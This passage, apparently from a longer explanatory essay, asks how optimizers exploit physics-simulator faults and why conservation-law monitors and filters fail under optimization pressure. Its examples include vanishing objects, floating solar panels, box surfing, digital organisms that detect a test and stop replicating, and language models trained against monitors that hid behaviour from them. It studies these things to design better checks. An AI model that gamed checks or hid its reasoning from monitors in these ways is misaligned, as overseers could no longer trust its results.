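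No optimizer produced these cancellations. If an optimizer were penalized for the net residual, any plan that paired a spurious gain with a spurious loss of the same size would escape the penalty. The plan would score higher overall if the gain helped the score more than the loss hurt it.

### Errors in the measurement

A monitor computes energy from a formula and a list of masses, either of which can be wrong. If the list gives a robot's foot half its true mass, the monitor records a spurious gain of 8 joules in the foot's kinetic energy as only 4. Monitors that estimate speeds and positions from images can make other errors. For example, an object that vanishes from a generated video no longer contributes to the energy estimate.

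A mistake in an energy formula can be harmless. Williamson, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Energy considerations in the Community Atmosphere Model (CAM)*, corrected an error in that model's energy formula, compared ten-year simulations with and without the correction, and found physically insignificant differences. But those simulations had no optimizer searching for weather that the wrong formula would favour.

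The same energy error can mean different things in two programs, because even experts can disagree about what to count. *PeTar* (2020) presents a program for simulating star clusters and compares it with an older one. The older program counts the full energy of every binary (a pair of stars orbiting each other), so the most tightly bound pair dominates its energy error. PeTar scales down the energy of binaries, which makes its energy error more informative about the cluster as a whole.

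### When an invisible error matters

Conservation checks are still useful. *Treecode2* (2026) notes that astronomers lack reference solutions for more than two bodies, and that simulations that keep energy and momentum within narrow tolerances are generally preferable to those that don't.

Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2014), in *On the minimal accuracy required for simulating self-gravitating systems*, measured how much such a check can guarantee for three bodies. They generated 10,000 random systems for each of four kinds of starting condition, and ran each system both with common methods and with enough precision that the first three decimal places stopped changing. In the comparison they plotted, about half of the runs with common methods had diverged, ending with an escaping star and a surviving pair quite unlike the correct ones. Yet the statistics of the whole set were indistinguishable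 from those of the accurate runs, provided energy stayed within a tenth of its initial value. *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations* (2014) describes a diverged solution as wandering at random through or near the states that the conservation laws allow.

This is reassuring for someone who wants averages, but an optimizer returns only the run with the best score. Suppose it searched 10,000 starting positions for the one that ejects a star fastest. If divergence were unrelated to ejection speed, the winner would have about an even chance of being a diverged run, in which case the true result from that position would probably be ordinary.

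Selecting a model only for good conservation can also favour a worse one. *PeTar* gives the example of treating every binary in a cluster as isolated from the other stars. Energy conservation improves a great deal because the program avoids the difficult close encounters, but the results are "completely wrong".

An error that conservation checks miss is still harmless if the simulator can't produce it. A reasonable physics engine wouldn't make carts collide from a metre away. But an engine that applied each collision at the start of the time step in which it was due would be early by up to one step. A cart at 3 m/s covers 5 centimetres in a step of 1/60 second. One such error might not matter, but a row of 21 carts has 20 collisions. If an optimizer could set the spacing so that each collision came almost a full step early, the last cart would be nearly a metre ahead of its correct position.

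Suppose a plan can use k different faults in adjustable amounts, and a monitor measures q residuals. For small amounts, each residual is roughly a weighted sum of the faults. Setting all the residuals to zero gives q equations in k unknowns, so if there are more faults than checks, some nonzero combination of faults satisfies them all. The arm has two faults, the collision bug and the excess friction, and one energy check, which is satisfied when the bug adds as much energy as the friction removes. The optimizer will favor this combination only if it also raises the score. If each joule from the bug adds 3 points and each joule lost to friction subtracts 1, the combination gains 2 points for each joule added and removed. If the points added and subtracted per joule are equal, it gains nothing.

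We should therefore compare the number of checks with the number of faults a plan can use, which may be far smaller than 33. A designer can remove the whole benefit of using these faults by checking every quantity through which they affect the score. Many faults also work in only one direction. If a simulator's faults only add energy, they can't cancel, and a single energy check can detect them all.

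When some useful fault remains unchecked, extra checks only change which exploit wins. Consider a jumping robot with a choice of four plans:

| Plan | Simulated height | Balance it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gains free energy by twitching | 180 cm | Energy |
| Turns sideways speed into upward speed in mid-air | 150 cm | Momentum |
| Relies on more grip than real ground has | 130 cm | None |
| Uses no fault | 100 cm | None |

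An energy check lowers the winning height to 150 cm, and adding a momentum check lowers it to 130 cm. More conservation checks won't lower it further. If the simulator had modelled grip correctly, the same two checks would have left the sound plan as the winner.

Rejecting plans can never raise the best simulated score, but it can make the winner's real performance better or worse. The robot that relies on extra grip might slip and fall in reality, while the twitching one might still have jumped 90 cm.

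### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy." The entry of that name in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that plans to make people happy by giving them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it considers inventing a new one. After more patches it behaves well for a while, until it becomes more capable and finds an option that none of the penalties cover. Each new plan differs from the last just enough to avoid the penalty.

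The argument depends on three conditions. The system must search for whatever satisfies its goal, so that blocking one plan leads it to others that work for the same reason. The set of possible plans must be too complicated for anyone to list the alternatives. The designers must also lack an exact test for what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a programmer can examine every square. Chess fails the third because a program can recognize checkmate exactly, so it doesn't need a list of bad moves to forbid.

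Optimizers in physics simulators usually meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on the type of error. The simulator's own equations are an exact standard for numerical error, even if checking against them takes a lot of computation. Model-form error can be fully checked only against the real world.

"Nearest" describes some searches better than others. Evolution and gradient descent move in small steps, so after a new penalty they tend to find a close variant of the old exploit, such as the same violation just below the tolerance. A search that samples widely returns whatever scores next best, as with the jumping robot, whose plans have little in common. The entry also implies that a check can work in a small search and fail in a larger one, because the larger search covers more plans.

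In the comments below the entry, Paul accepts most of the reasoning but doubts that it describes a separate problem. He thinks a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus some improvised penalties "looks totally doomed" anyway, so sensible designers won't build one. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options whatever their designers intend. Paul's objection is weaker for physics simulators, because engineers routinely maximize an explicit score with penalties attached.

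Another response is to have the system learn the rule behind the patches. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that receives separate orders not to break white, blue and red vases. The robot should infer that it mustn't break any vase. A commenter points out that this works only when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole. In mechanics, the designers already know much of the general rule, because the equations of motion cover energy, momentum and timing together. But satisfying those equations doesn't show that the simulator has the right value for friction with the ground.

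The comments also describe Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required some ships to stay behind as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organizers made the swap slower, but by Lenat's account the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of these, a damaged ship sank itself so it wouldn't slow the fleet. Unlike those rule changes, a monitor that only reads trajectories can't add faults to a simulator. But a penalty can make an existing fault newly useful, because excess friction that once only wasted the robot's energy can now hide a collision bug.

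## What happened when physical checks were put into the objective?

Researchers have included physical checks in the score for video generation, equation solving, solar design and a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Most wanted better results in their own field and weren't testing whether a check stays reliable under optimization. Their results still bear on the two predictions, that violations settle just under the tolerance and that errors move to something nobody checks. Several researchers describe errors that moved, and some describe repairs that seem to have held, but none measured what happens at an energy tolerance.

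### Videos in which objects vanish

A video generator can act as a learned world model, since it predicts what will happen next in a scene. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an existing generator, Open-Sora, on 50,000 simulated clips of objects that fell, flew through the air or slid on ramps. They then trained it further to keep each object's acceleration constant, with a method they call NewtonRewards. Here the optimizer changes the world model itself instead of searching for plans inside it.

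If acceleration is constant, velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next:

v_next − v_now = v_now − v_previous

A separate network estimates velocity from the video as optical flow, φ, which records how far the image at each pixel moves between frames. The training penalty is the squared size of

φ_next − 2φ_now + φ_previous

This expression is zero for any constant acceleration, so an object that fell at half the proper rate would pass. So would a video in which nothing moves. As written, the formula compares the same pixel in successive frames, and the flow at a pixel jumps when the edge of a moving object reaches it. Even a perfect video of a falling ball therefore has a small positive residual, unlike a video with no motion.

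Le and colleagues added a second reward, which they call mass conservation. It compares visual features of each generated frame with those of the matching frame in a simulated reference video, to keep the object looking as it does there. Despite the name, it doesn't measure mass or test a conservation law.

Without this second reward, objects disappeared or barely moved. The table gives the results in the paper's units. Lower residuals and errors are better, and the errors measure how much each object's motion differs from its motion in the correct video.

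| Training | Vertical residual | Horizontal residual | Mean speed | Acceleration error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before NewtonRewards | 0.001142 | 0.000509 | 0.1017 | 3.324 | 0.1098 |
| Acceleration penalty only | 0.000331 | 0.000986 | 0.0339 | 2.535 | 0.1055 |
| Both rewards | 0.000511 | 0.000194 | 0.0714 | 3.043 | 0.0962 |

With the acceleration penalty alone, the vertical residual fell by 71% and the mean speed by 67%. If the reported residual scales with speed, as the expression above does, slowing everything to a third of its speed would account for nearly all of that improvement. The horizontal residual almost doubled. A rough total of the two directions fell by 20% with the penalty alone and by 57% with both rewards. So the collapse wasn't a good way to reduce the residual, and it probably happened because it was easy to reach in training.

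The comparisons with the correct videos weren't part of the training score, so they can serve as held-out checks. All of them improved under the acceleration penalty alone. Acceleration error fell by 23.75%, compared with 8.46% under both rewards together, so choosing between the two models by that measure would have meant picking the one whose objects vanish.

Jitter is a likely reason. Le and colleagues calculate acceleration from the change in an object's position across three successive frames, divided by the square of the time between frames. At 16 frames per second, an error of one centimetre in the middle position produces an acceleration error of about 5 m/s², half the acceleration due to gravity. An object that hardly moves may have little jitter, so its acceleration error can be low even when its motion is wrong. Position error, which is less sensitive to jitter, improved by only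 4% with the penalty alone, compared with 12% with both rewards.

The case supports the prediction that errors move, because training improved the vertical residual but made it less reliable that the object was still there and moving, which the penalty didn't cover. The case doesn't test the prediction about tolerances, since the penalty applies to every residual, however small.

The second reward worked fairly well as a repair. Mean speed still ended 30% below its starting value, which could be a milder form of the same collapse or a correction of motion that had been too fast. Velocity error fell by 5.87%, which makes a correction more likely. The full method, trained only on simulated videos, also improved five measures of accuracy by an average of 4.15% on 361 real videos of falling objects. But the repair needs a reference video that shows the right answer, and an engineer searching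 for a new design doesn't have one.

Even a reward that compares generated video directly with real footage can lead to unrealistic motion. In *PhysRVG*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on collisions, pendulums, falls and rolling objects. The reward depended on the average distance between an object's positions in the generated and real videos. The model increasingly tended to generate simple straight-line motion and avoid collisions. Zhang and colleagues then detected collisions from sudden changes in acceleration and gave the frames around them more weight. With this and other changes to the training, the average distance was 15, compared with 103 for the next-best of the general-purpose models they tested.

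The model had improved on easy motion but not on the hard part. The error hadn't moved to an unchecked quantity, because the reward already measured position in every generated frame. Averaging over a whole trajectory can hide this kind of failure. No conservation law was involved here, but an energy residual averaged over thousands of smooth steps and one bad impact could hide a similar failure.

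### Zero as an answer

Physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, can also pass a physics check with an empty answer, and researchers have studied the problem for years. A PINN learns a function that satisfies a differential equation. The network takes a position x and a time t and returns a value u, which might be a temperature or the height of a wave. Training reduces the equation's squared residual at sample points, along with any mismatch with the starting values and the conditions at the edges.

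A standard test is the convection equation, which describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β · ∂u/∂x = 0

If the pattern starts as sin x, the correct solution is sin(x − βt). But u = 0 also satisfies the equation at every point, and only the starting values rule it out. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) reports that PINNs learn the correct solution easily when the pattern's speed, β, is low. At β = 50, a common setting for the test, an ordinary PINN returns zero over most of the region.

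*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) explains how zero values can spread during training. The correct solution has to spread inward from the starting values and the edges, because the value at each point depends on the values nearby. If interior points settle on zero first, they pull their neighbours to zero too, and the correct solution may never reach them.

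Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied how the number of sample points affects accuracy. They found that with few points, a PINN can learn a trivial solution that satisfies the physics penalty by definition. By choosing the points differently and adding another penalty, they got competitive results on benchmark problems with up to 80% fewer points.

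A check is weaker still if training can alter it. Some solvers multiply the residual by a set of test functions and require each product to average zero over the whole region, rather than testing the residual point by point. *Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer* (2025) examines the case where the test functions come from the network being trained. The network can then learn functions that have no overlap with the true solution, and a solution of zero passes every test. The paper avoids this by using a fixed set of test functions.

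In these cases, as with the vanishing objects, no separate score rewards the error. Training settles on the empty answer because it is easier to reach than the correct one. So an error can end up in a place that a check doesn't cover, even when the error improves no score except the check's own.

### Errors between the sample points

An answer that is a wave in one region and zero in another has to break the equation where it changes from one to the other. To see where this happened, Andersen and Matsubara trained a network on 400 points inside the region, tested it on 10,000 random ones, and plotted the residual. The loss fell at the training points but stayed high at the test points. In the worst areas, the residual dipped at each training point and rose on either side.

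A short calculation shows that a wrong answer can pass such a check perfectly. Multiply the correct solution of the convection equation by a factor A that depends only on time:

u = A(t) · sin(x − βt)

When we put this into the equation, the terms containing β cancel and leave a residual of

A′(t) · sin(x − βt)

where A′ is the rate at which A changes. Now let A stay at 1 up to one row of sample points, drop smoothly to 0 before the next row, and stay there. A′ is zero on every row, so the residual is zero at every sample point. The starting values are right and the conditions at the edges hold, yet the wave has disappeared for good. If the 400 points form a 20-by-20 grid over one unit of time, the rows are about 0.05 apart, and a smooth drop between two of them can produce a residual of about 30 in the gap.

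Other researchers had blamed these failures on imprecise arithmetic, because 64-bit numbers gave good solutions where 32-bit numbers didn't. Andersen and Matsubara point out that an earlier success on the wave equation had used 10,201 sample points. When they used only 144 points, training failed even with 64-bit numbers. They conclude that the network overfits, meaning it fits the sample points but does poorly between them.

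Their remedy is to penalize the slope of the residual at each sample point as well as its size. A residual that is zero at a point but climbs steeply on either side now adds to the loss. This cut the average relative error on the convection equation to about 0.0005%, from 0.59% for the best earlier method they compared, and used 800 points instead of 10,403. On the wave equation, the error fell from 0.8% to 0.04%, with 444 points instead of 10,504. An ordinary penalty on large network weights, which has nothing to do with physics, also prevented the collapse on the convection equation, but training took longer and the test loss stayed higher.

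A wrong answer can still satisfy the slope penalty. In the calculation above, A could start and finish its drop gently enough that the residual had zero size and zero slope on every row. The network didn't end up with an answer like this on any of the four equations in the study. The penalty seems to have worked by making wrong answers harder to reach than the right one.

Some results closely match the prediction that errors move. A network with 64-bit numbers and no slope penalty first learned the solution to the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solutions have sharp boundaries. Late in training, its loss at the test points began to rise, which Andersen and Matsubara attribute to memorizing the training points. Further optimization against the check therefore made the answer worse at points the check didn't cover. However, these errors were in the same equation, not in another physical quantity.

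PINNs are also relatively easy to fix. On these test problems, the equation, starting values and boundary conditions together allow only one solution, so checking more points brings the network closer to it. Checking energy and momentum at more moments wouldn't help in the same way, because a wrong trajectory can satisfy both balances throughout.

### Repairs to a solar simulator

The sequence of exploits and repairs is clearer in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), which describes a search for three-dimensional solar panel structures that would collect more sunlight than a flat panel. A language model wrote programs that generated shapes, and a tree search developed the programs that scored well. The score was the energy a simulator predicted for one June day in Boston. For each six-minute step of that day,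 the simulator traced rays from small patches of each panel toward the sun, checked whether other panels blocked them, and followed reflected light for one bounce.

The first designs were about four times as efficient as a flat plate, but some of their panels hung in the air without support. The light calculation may have been correct, since a floating panel would catch that light. The simulator modelled only optics, so nothing in the score required the panels to be supported. The team's coding agent spotted the problem and wrote a check that starts from panels on the ground and follows shared corners from one panel to the next. A structure receives a heavy penalty if the check can't reach every panel.

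The next search again produced high scores, this time with slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps were so small that rounding made the ray tracer miss the material between them. Light passed through solid panels, which cast no shadows, so several panels could collect the same sunlight. Some designs also avoided shadows because they had parts outside the permitted space. The team added penalties for overlap and enforced the boundaries.

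After the connectivity check removed the floating panels, the next winning designs exploited a different part of the simulator, which supports the prediction that errors move. What a monitor catches also depends on which law it checks. An energy check could have caught designs that collected the same light several times, because panels can't absorb more power than the sunlight crossing their outline, as seen from the sun. It would have passed the floating panels, because their fault was mechanical.

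After the patches, the search produced designs that Brenner and colleagues consider valid. Their best structure with five times the panel area of a flat plate collected 2.3 times as much energy as the plate. This was 2.9% more than an open cube of the same area, which human designers had proposed in 2012. Another design used 40% less panel area than the cube and collected 89% as much energy. The case is evidence that patching can eventually stop, and that a search can find useful designs once its easier exploits are gone.

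The strength of that evidence depends on how well anyone looked for remaining exploits. The coding agent and a human expert examined the designs, but the reported yields come from the patched simulator. A minor fault in the ray tracer could explain an advantage as small as 2.9%. A second ray tracer or a physical model would be a better test.

The search also tried only about 200 candidates in each of the two runs with tighter area limits. When the team allowed up to 20 times the flat plate's area, the best design collected slightly less energy than the one with five times the area. Brenner and colleagues take this as a hint of a physical ceiling, because crowded panels shade one another. But the smaller structure also met the looser limit, so a thorough search should have done at least as well. If the search missed a better design the team already knew, it could have missed exploits too.

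### Hide-and-seek

A new exploit can appear after a long period of training. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps in MuJoCo, the physics engine from the grip experiments. Hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse.

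The first version of the playground had no edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes a similar trick with a box and says it appeared only in rare cases. The researchers enclosed the playground and penalised any agent 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

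The agents then began to play as the researchers had hoped. After about 25 million games, hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the playground. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter.

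Box surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. If it grips the box beneath it, the box moves too. Real people can't do this because they can only move forward by pushing something else backward. But a conservation monitor that took its forces from the simulator would count the agent's push among them and find no residual.

Other exploits relied on errors in how the simulator handled contact. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the playground at the right angle, so that the ramps went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. OpenAI writes in its account of the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to use an environment or its physics engine.

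Hide-and-seek is weaker evidence about monitors than the solar search, because the penalty depended on where an agent was, not on whether its motion obeyed physics. The flaw that allowed box surfing was there from the start, and seekers began to use it after the hiders took away their ramps, so the penalty didn't obviously cause the change. The ramps that went through the wall are more closely connected to the repair, since the researchers had put up walls to stop the endless running.

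The long gap before box surfing matters for judging repairs. About 270 million games passed between the hiders learning to defend against ramps and the first box surfing. A team that stopped halfway through that period might have concluded that its playground was sound. The sequence did eventually slow down. Hiders learned to lock the boxes as well, although teams of one or two often ran out of time, and Baker and colleagues doubt that this playground would produce more stages.

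### The missing test of an energy tolerance

None of these experiments set an energy tolerance, optimized against it and recorded the residuals of the winning plans. NewtonRewards and the PINNs penalize residuals of every size, so there is no threshold for violations to cluster just below. Their training also has no separate goal that a larger violation would help achieve, such as a faster swimmer or a higher jump. The check for floating panels is pass-or-fail, so no panel can be slightly below its limit.

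The solar slivers come closest to being a violation too small to flag, because their gaps were too narrow for the ray tracer to detect. But this limit came from the simulator's arithmetic, not a monitor's tolerance. The paper describes the gaps only as sub-millimetre, which doesn't show whether they clustered near the largest size the ray tracer would miss. The team also didn't vary the ray tracer's precision to see whether the gaps changed with it.

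Hide-and-seek had an explicit threshold, and the hiders used the space up to the edge of the playground, leaving the ramps there, as far as possible from their shelter. This limit resembles the power caps on underwater vehicles, since distance is useful in the game and is unrelated to simulator error. The prediction that violations will settle just under an energy tolerance therefore still rests on the mathematics of constrained optimization and on experiments with other kinds of limits.

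## Does rejecting flagged plans avoid the problem that penalising them creates?

If a filter runs only after the optimizer has proposed all its candidates, the monitor's results can't influence the proposals, so the optimizer can't adapt its plans to escape detection. But the user still takes the highest-scoring plan that passes, and that plan may be an exploit the monitor missed. In a large search, this outcome can be almost certain.

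### Picking the best of 10,000 plans

Suppose that 1% of candidate plans are exploits, and that the monitor flags 95% of exploits and passes 99% of sound plans. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 100 are exploits. Rejecting the flagged plans removes about 95 of these, along with about 99 of the 9,900 sound plans. A plan picked at random from the 9,806 that remain has about a 0.05% chance of being an exploit.

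Now suppose that every exploit outscores every sound plan, and that the user takes the best plan that passes. The winner is an exploit unless the filter has caught them all. Let p be the share of exploits among the candidates, m the fraction of exploits that the monitor misses, and N the number of candidates. Each candidate has a probability pm of being an undetected exploit, so the probability that the winner is one is

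1 − (1 − pm)ᴺ

With the numbers above, this is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. The monitor's false alarms don't appear in the formula, because the sound plans would have lost anyway.

The table shows how the probability that an exploit wins depends on the search size and the share of exploits the monitor catches.

| Candidates | No filter | Catches 95% | Catches 99% | Catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
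| 100 | 63% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 39% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The original filter cuts the risk from 63% to about 5% with 100 candidates, but makes almost no difference with 10,000. The remaining risk depends on the expected number of undetected exploits, Npm, so making the search ten times larger cancels the benefit of a monitor that misses a tenth as many exploits. To keep the risk at 1% with 10,000 candidates, the monitor could miss only one exploit in 10,000.

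A second filter helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two such filters that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, and the risk with 10,000 candidates would fall to 22%. Two energy checks that use the same wrong list of masses would reduce the risk much less.

### What the 99.3% depends on

The assumption that every exploit outscores every sound plan matters most. Suppose instead that sound plans' scores follow a bell curve and exploits' scores follow the same curve shifted upward. With a shift of one standard deviation, an exploit scores highest only about 1.5% of the time. This rises to 17% for two standard deviations, 62% for three and 93% for four. A small advantage isn't enough because the best of 9,801 sound plans is usually almost four standard deviations above average, and only about five exploits are left to beat it. Filters are therefore least reliable where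 a fault offers gains that no sound plan can approach, as when a collision bug threw Sims's creatures into the air.

The calculation also treats each exploit as a separate chance for the monitor to fail, but the monitor tends to catch or miss exploits of the same fault together. If all 100 exploits use one collision bug, and the monitor has a 95% chance of detecting that bug, an exploit wins 5% of the time, however large the search is. With ten unrelated faults, the monitor has a 40% chance of missing at least one, and with twenty, a 64% chance. Someone testing a monitor therefore learns more from a few different faults than from hundreds of variants of one.

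An average catch rate can also misstate the risk. If large violations score best and are easiest to detect, the exploits that get past the monitor will mostly be small ones with little advantage, and the risk will be lower than 99.3%. The risk will be higher if the monitor misses the highest-scoring fault.

The user can also select less strictly, by picking at random from the top 1% of the plans that pass. That group contains about 98 plans, including the five exploits, so the pick is an exploit only about 5% of the time. Selecting this way gives a somewhat lower score.

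### When the optimizer learns from the monitor

In these calculations, the share of exploits among the proposals stays fixed, but learning changes that share. Suppose an evolutionary search starts with the same mix of plans, with no false alarms or mutations. In each generation, exploits leave twice as many offspring as sound plans. In one version of the search, plans breed according to score alone, while in the other, flagged plans leave no offspring.

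| Share of proposals | At the start | After 11 generations, score only | After 11 generations, flagged plans removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 99% | 4.6% | 49% |
| Exploits that the monitor flags | 0.95% | 91% | 0% |
| Undetected exploits | 0.05% | 4.8% | 51% |

In both versions, about half of the plans that pass the monitor are now exploits, because undetected exploits leave more offspring than sound plans whether or not the monitor affects selection. Keeping the monitor out of selection does preserve the warning, because 91% of the proposals trigger an alarm when only the score decides which plans reproduce, and the user will almost certainly notice that something is wrong. When flagged plans leave no offspring, the alarms stop after the first generation, although half of the proposals end up as exploits. The monitor hasn't changed, but its catch rate has fallen from 95% to zero.

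A filter inside a learning loop can have much the same effect as a penalty. This depends on whether the monitor's results reach the process that generates new plans.

A penalty that grows steeply enough with the measured violation can also lead the optimizer from a detected exploit to an undetected one, because each small reduction in the violation raises the score until the monitor no longer flags the plan. A filter applied after the search would have discarded the original plan.

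Lehman and colleagues describe a filter that failed in this way. Charles Ofria evolved digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, and tried to remove every mutant that replicated faster than its parent in an isolated test. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop replicating. After he randomized the inputs, they only sometimes did the tasks that sped up replication, so some still passed. He succeeded by tracking lineages in the real run and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This check was also part of the selection, so a check can work inside a learning loop if it measures the right quantity under the conditions that matter.

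A repair loop that reports why a plan failed can also lead the optimizer to evade a check, but more slowly, because it gives feedback once per run instead of once per candidate. The solar panel search went through several such rounds. A detailed report helps more than a simple failure notice. For example, a report that energy rose by 3 joules when the left foot landed shows where to look, whether a person revises the plan or a program does so in response to a formal verifier. Fixing the contact code would remove the fault for every plan, but adjusting the landing until the message disappears might leave an energy gain just below the tolerance.

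### How held-out checks wear out

In practice, people look at the results of a held-out check and then change something. Each time someone rejects a plan because of the check and reruns the search, some information about the check reaches the optimizer.

Statisticians have studied the same problem with a holdout set, which is data that an analyst sets aside for testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, derive a simple limit. Suppose that a randomly drawn holdout set has a probability of at most β of wrongly passing any particular bad plan. After k yes-or-no answers, the search can have received at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers, each leading to one final plan. The probability of ending with a bad plan that passes is therefore at most

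2ᵏ · β

To apply this to a robot, an engineer could draw 1,000 random test conditions, with different pushes, friction values and starting positions, and run them in a slower but more accurate simulator. A plan that fails in 1% of all such conditions would pass all 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The upper limit on that probability rises to 4.4% after ten yes-or-no answers, and after 15 it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

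Answers reveal less when they are nearly always the same. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method stops answering after a set number of failures. If the engineer allows 1,000 queries but only one failure, there are 1,001 possible sequences of answers, because the failure either never happens or happens at one of 1,000 points. The limit is then 4.3%, about the same as for ten unrestricted answers. But an optimizer whose plans often fail would use up this allowance almost immediately.

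Their other method, Thresholdout, handles numerical results, such as the fraction of conditions in which a plan stays within its energy tolerance. It compares the average on conditions the optimizer can see with the average on hidden ones. If the two are close, it returns only the visible average. Otherwise it returns the hidden average with random noise added, and counts this towards a limit on how many times it can do so. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden conditions, provided that the number of times the visible average is misleading grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden conditions.

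The guarantee needs a lot of data. Suppose an engineer wants 1,000 answers accurate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, and allows for one misleading result. With the constants in the theorem, this takes about 1.7 million hidden conditions. If the engineer had fixed all 1,000 plans in advance, a standard bound would require only about 530 conditions. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but few people could run a slow simulator more than a million times for each plan.

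Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied leaderboards for machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions and see their scores on hidden data. A team can submit random answers, keep the submissions that happen to do well, and combine them by majority vote. It will climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the problem. With k submissions and n hidden examples, an ordinary leaderboard's error under this attack grows at least as fast as

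√(k/n)

The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its error is at most on the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 hidden examples, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but increases the second by only about 13%.

In practice, holdout sets often stay reliable for longer than the worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest for predicting photo quality and found little overfitting. They suggest that competitors who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their old one are already doing roughly what the Ladder does. The Ladder's guarantee weakens when one competitor has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten optimizer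 runs that shared one held-out check and pooled what they learned could likewise need ten times as many test conditions.

These results apply to a physics check only if it includes something random that is hidden from the optimizer. Hidden pushes and friction values qualify if they come from the range the robot will meet in use. An energy formula applied to a known trajectory doesn't qualify, because it always gives the same answer for that trajectory. A larger holdout set also wouldn't help an energy check find a fault that leaves energy unchanged.

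### Training on a check or saving it

Even so, there is a good reason to give the optimizer feedback. A check that gives none can't train it to propose plans that obey the laws of physics. If only one proposal in a million obeys them, a search of 10,000 candidates will contain such a plan about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of searches, even a perfect filter will reject every candidate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, trained a small language model to write programs that animate physical scenes, such as a ball leaving a ramp. Other AI models checked each video against 4 to 12 yes-or-no questions, and the program earned a reward only if every answer was yes. Three models voted on the rewards, and a fourth, which had no part in the rewards, did the final test. The share of animations that passed this test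 rose from 4.4% to 11.1%. People agreed with the fourth model's verdicts 88.2% of the time before this stage of training and 88.7% afterwards. The team found no clear evidence that the language model had learned to exploit flaws in the other models' scoring.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. After training, about 89% of the animations still failed the test, and people may agree easily about failures. The 11.3% disagreement could in principle include every animation that passed, so it would be more useful to know how many of the passing animations people accepted. Much of the improvement also came from the share of programs that produced a playable video, which rose from 30% to 81.5%. Among playable videos, the share that passed went from about 15% to 14%. The newly playable videos may have shown harder scenes, and the team reports that accuracy still improved after controlling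 for this. The feedback clearly taught the model to produce working animations, but the main figures don't show how much physics it learned.

Developers of language models also have to choose whether to train on a check or reserve it for monitoring. Language models trained against a monitor have sometimes continued the unwanted behaviour and hidden it from the monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not see its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The aim is to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which OpenAI's graders accidentally had access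 to the reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company tests how reliably monitors detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before release. An engineer could test a held-out physics check in a similar way by planting a known fault in a copy of the simulator, letting the optimizer find it, and seeing whether the check still flags it.

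With several checks available, the engineer can train on some and keep others out of training. Suppose two monitors each catch 95% of exploits and their errors are independent. In the evolutionary search, removing the plans flagged by the first monitor left a population in which 51% were exploits, none of which that monitor could detect. The second would flag 95% of them, or about 48% of all proposals. If the search had used both monitors to select which plans could breed, neither would flag anything now.

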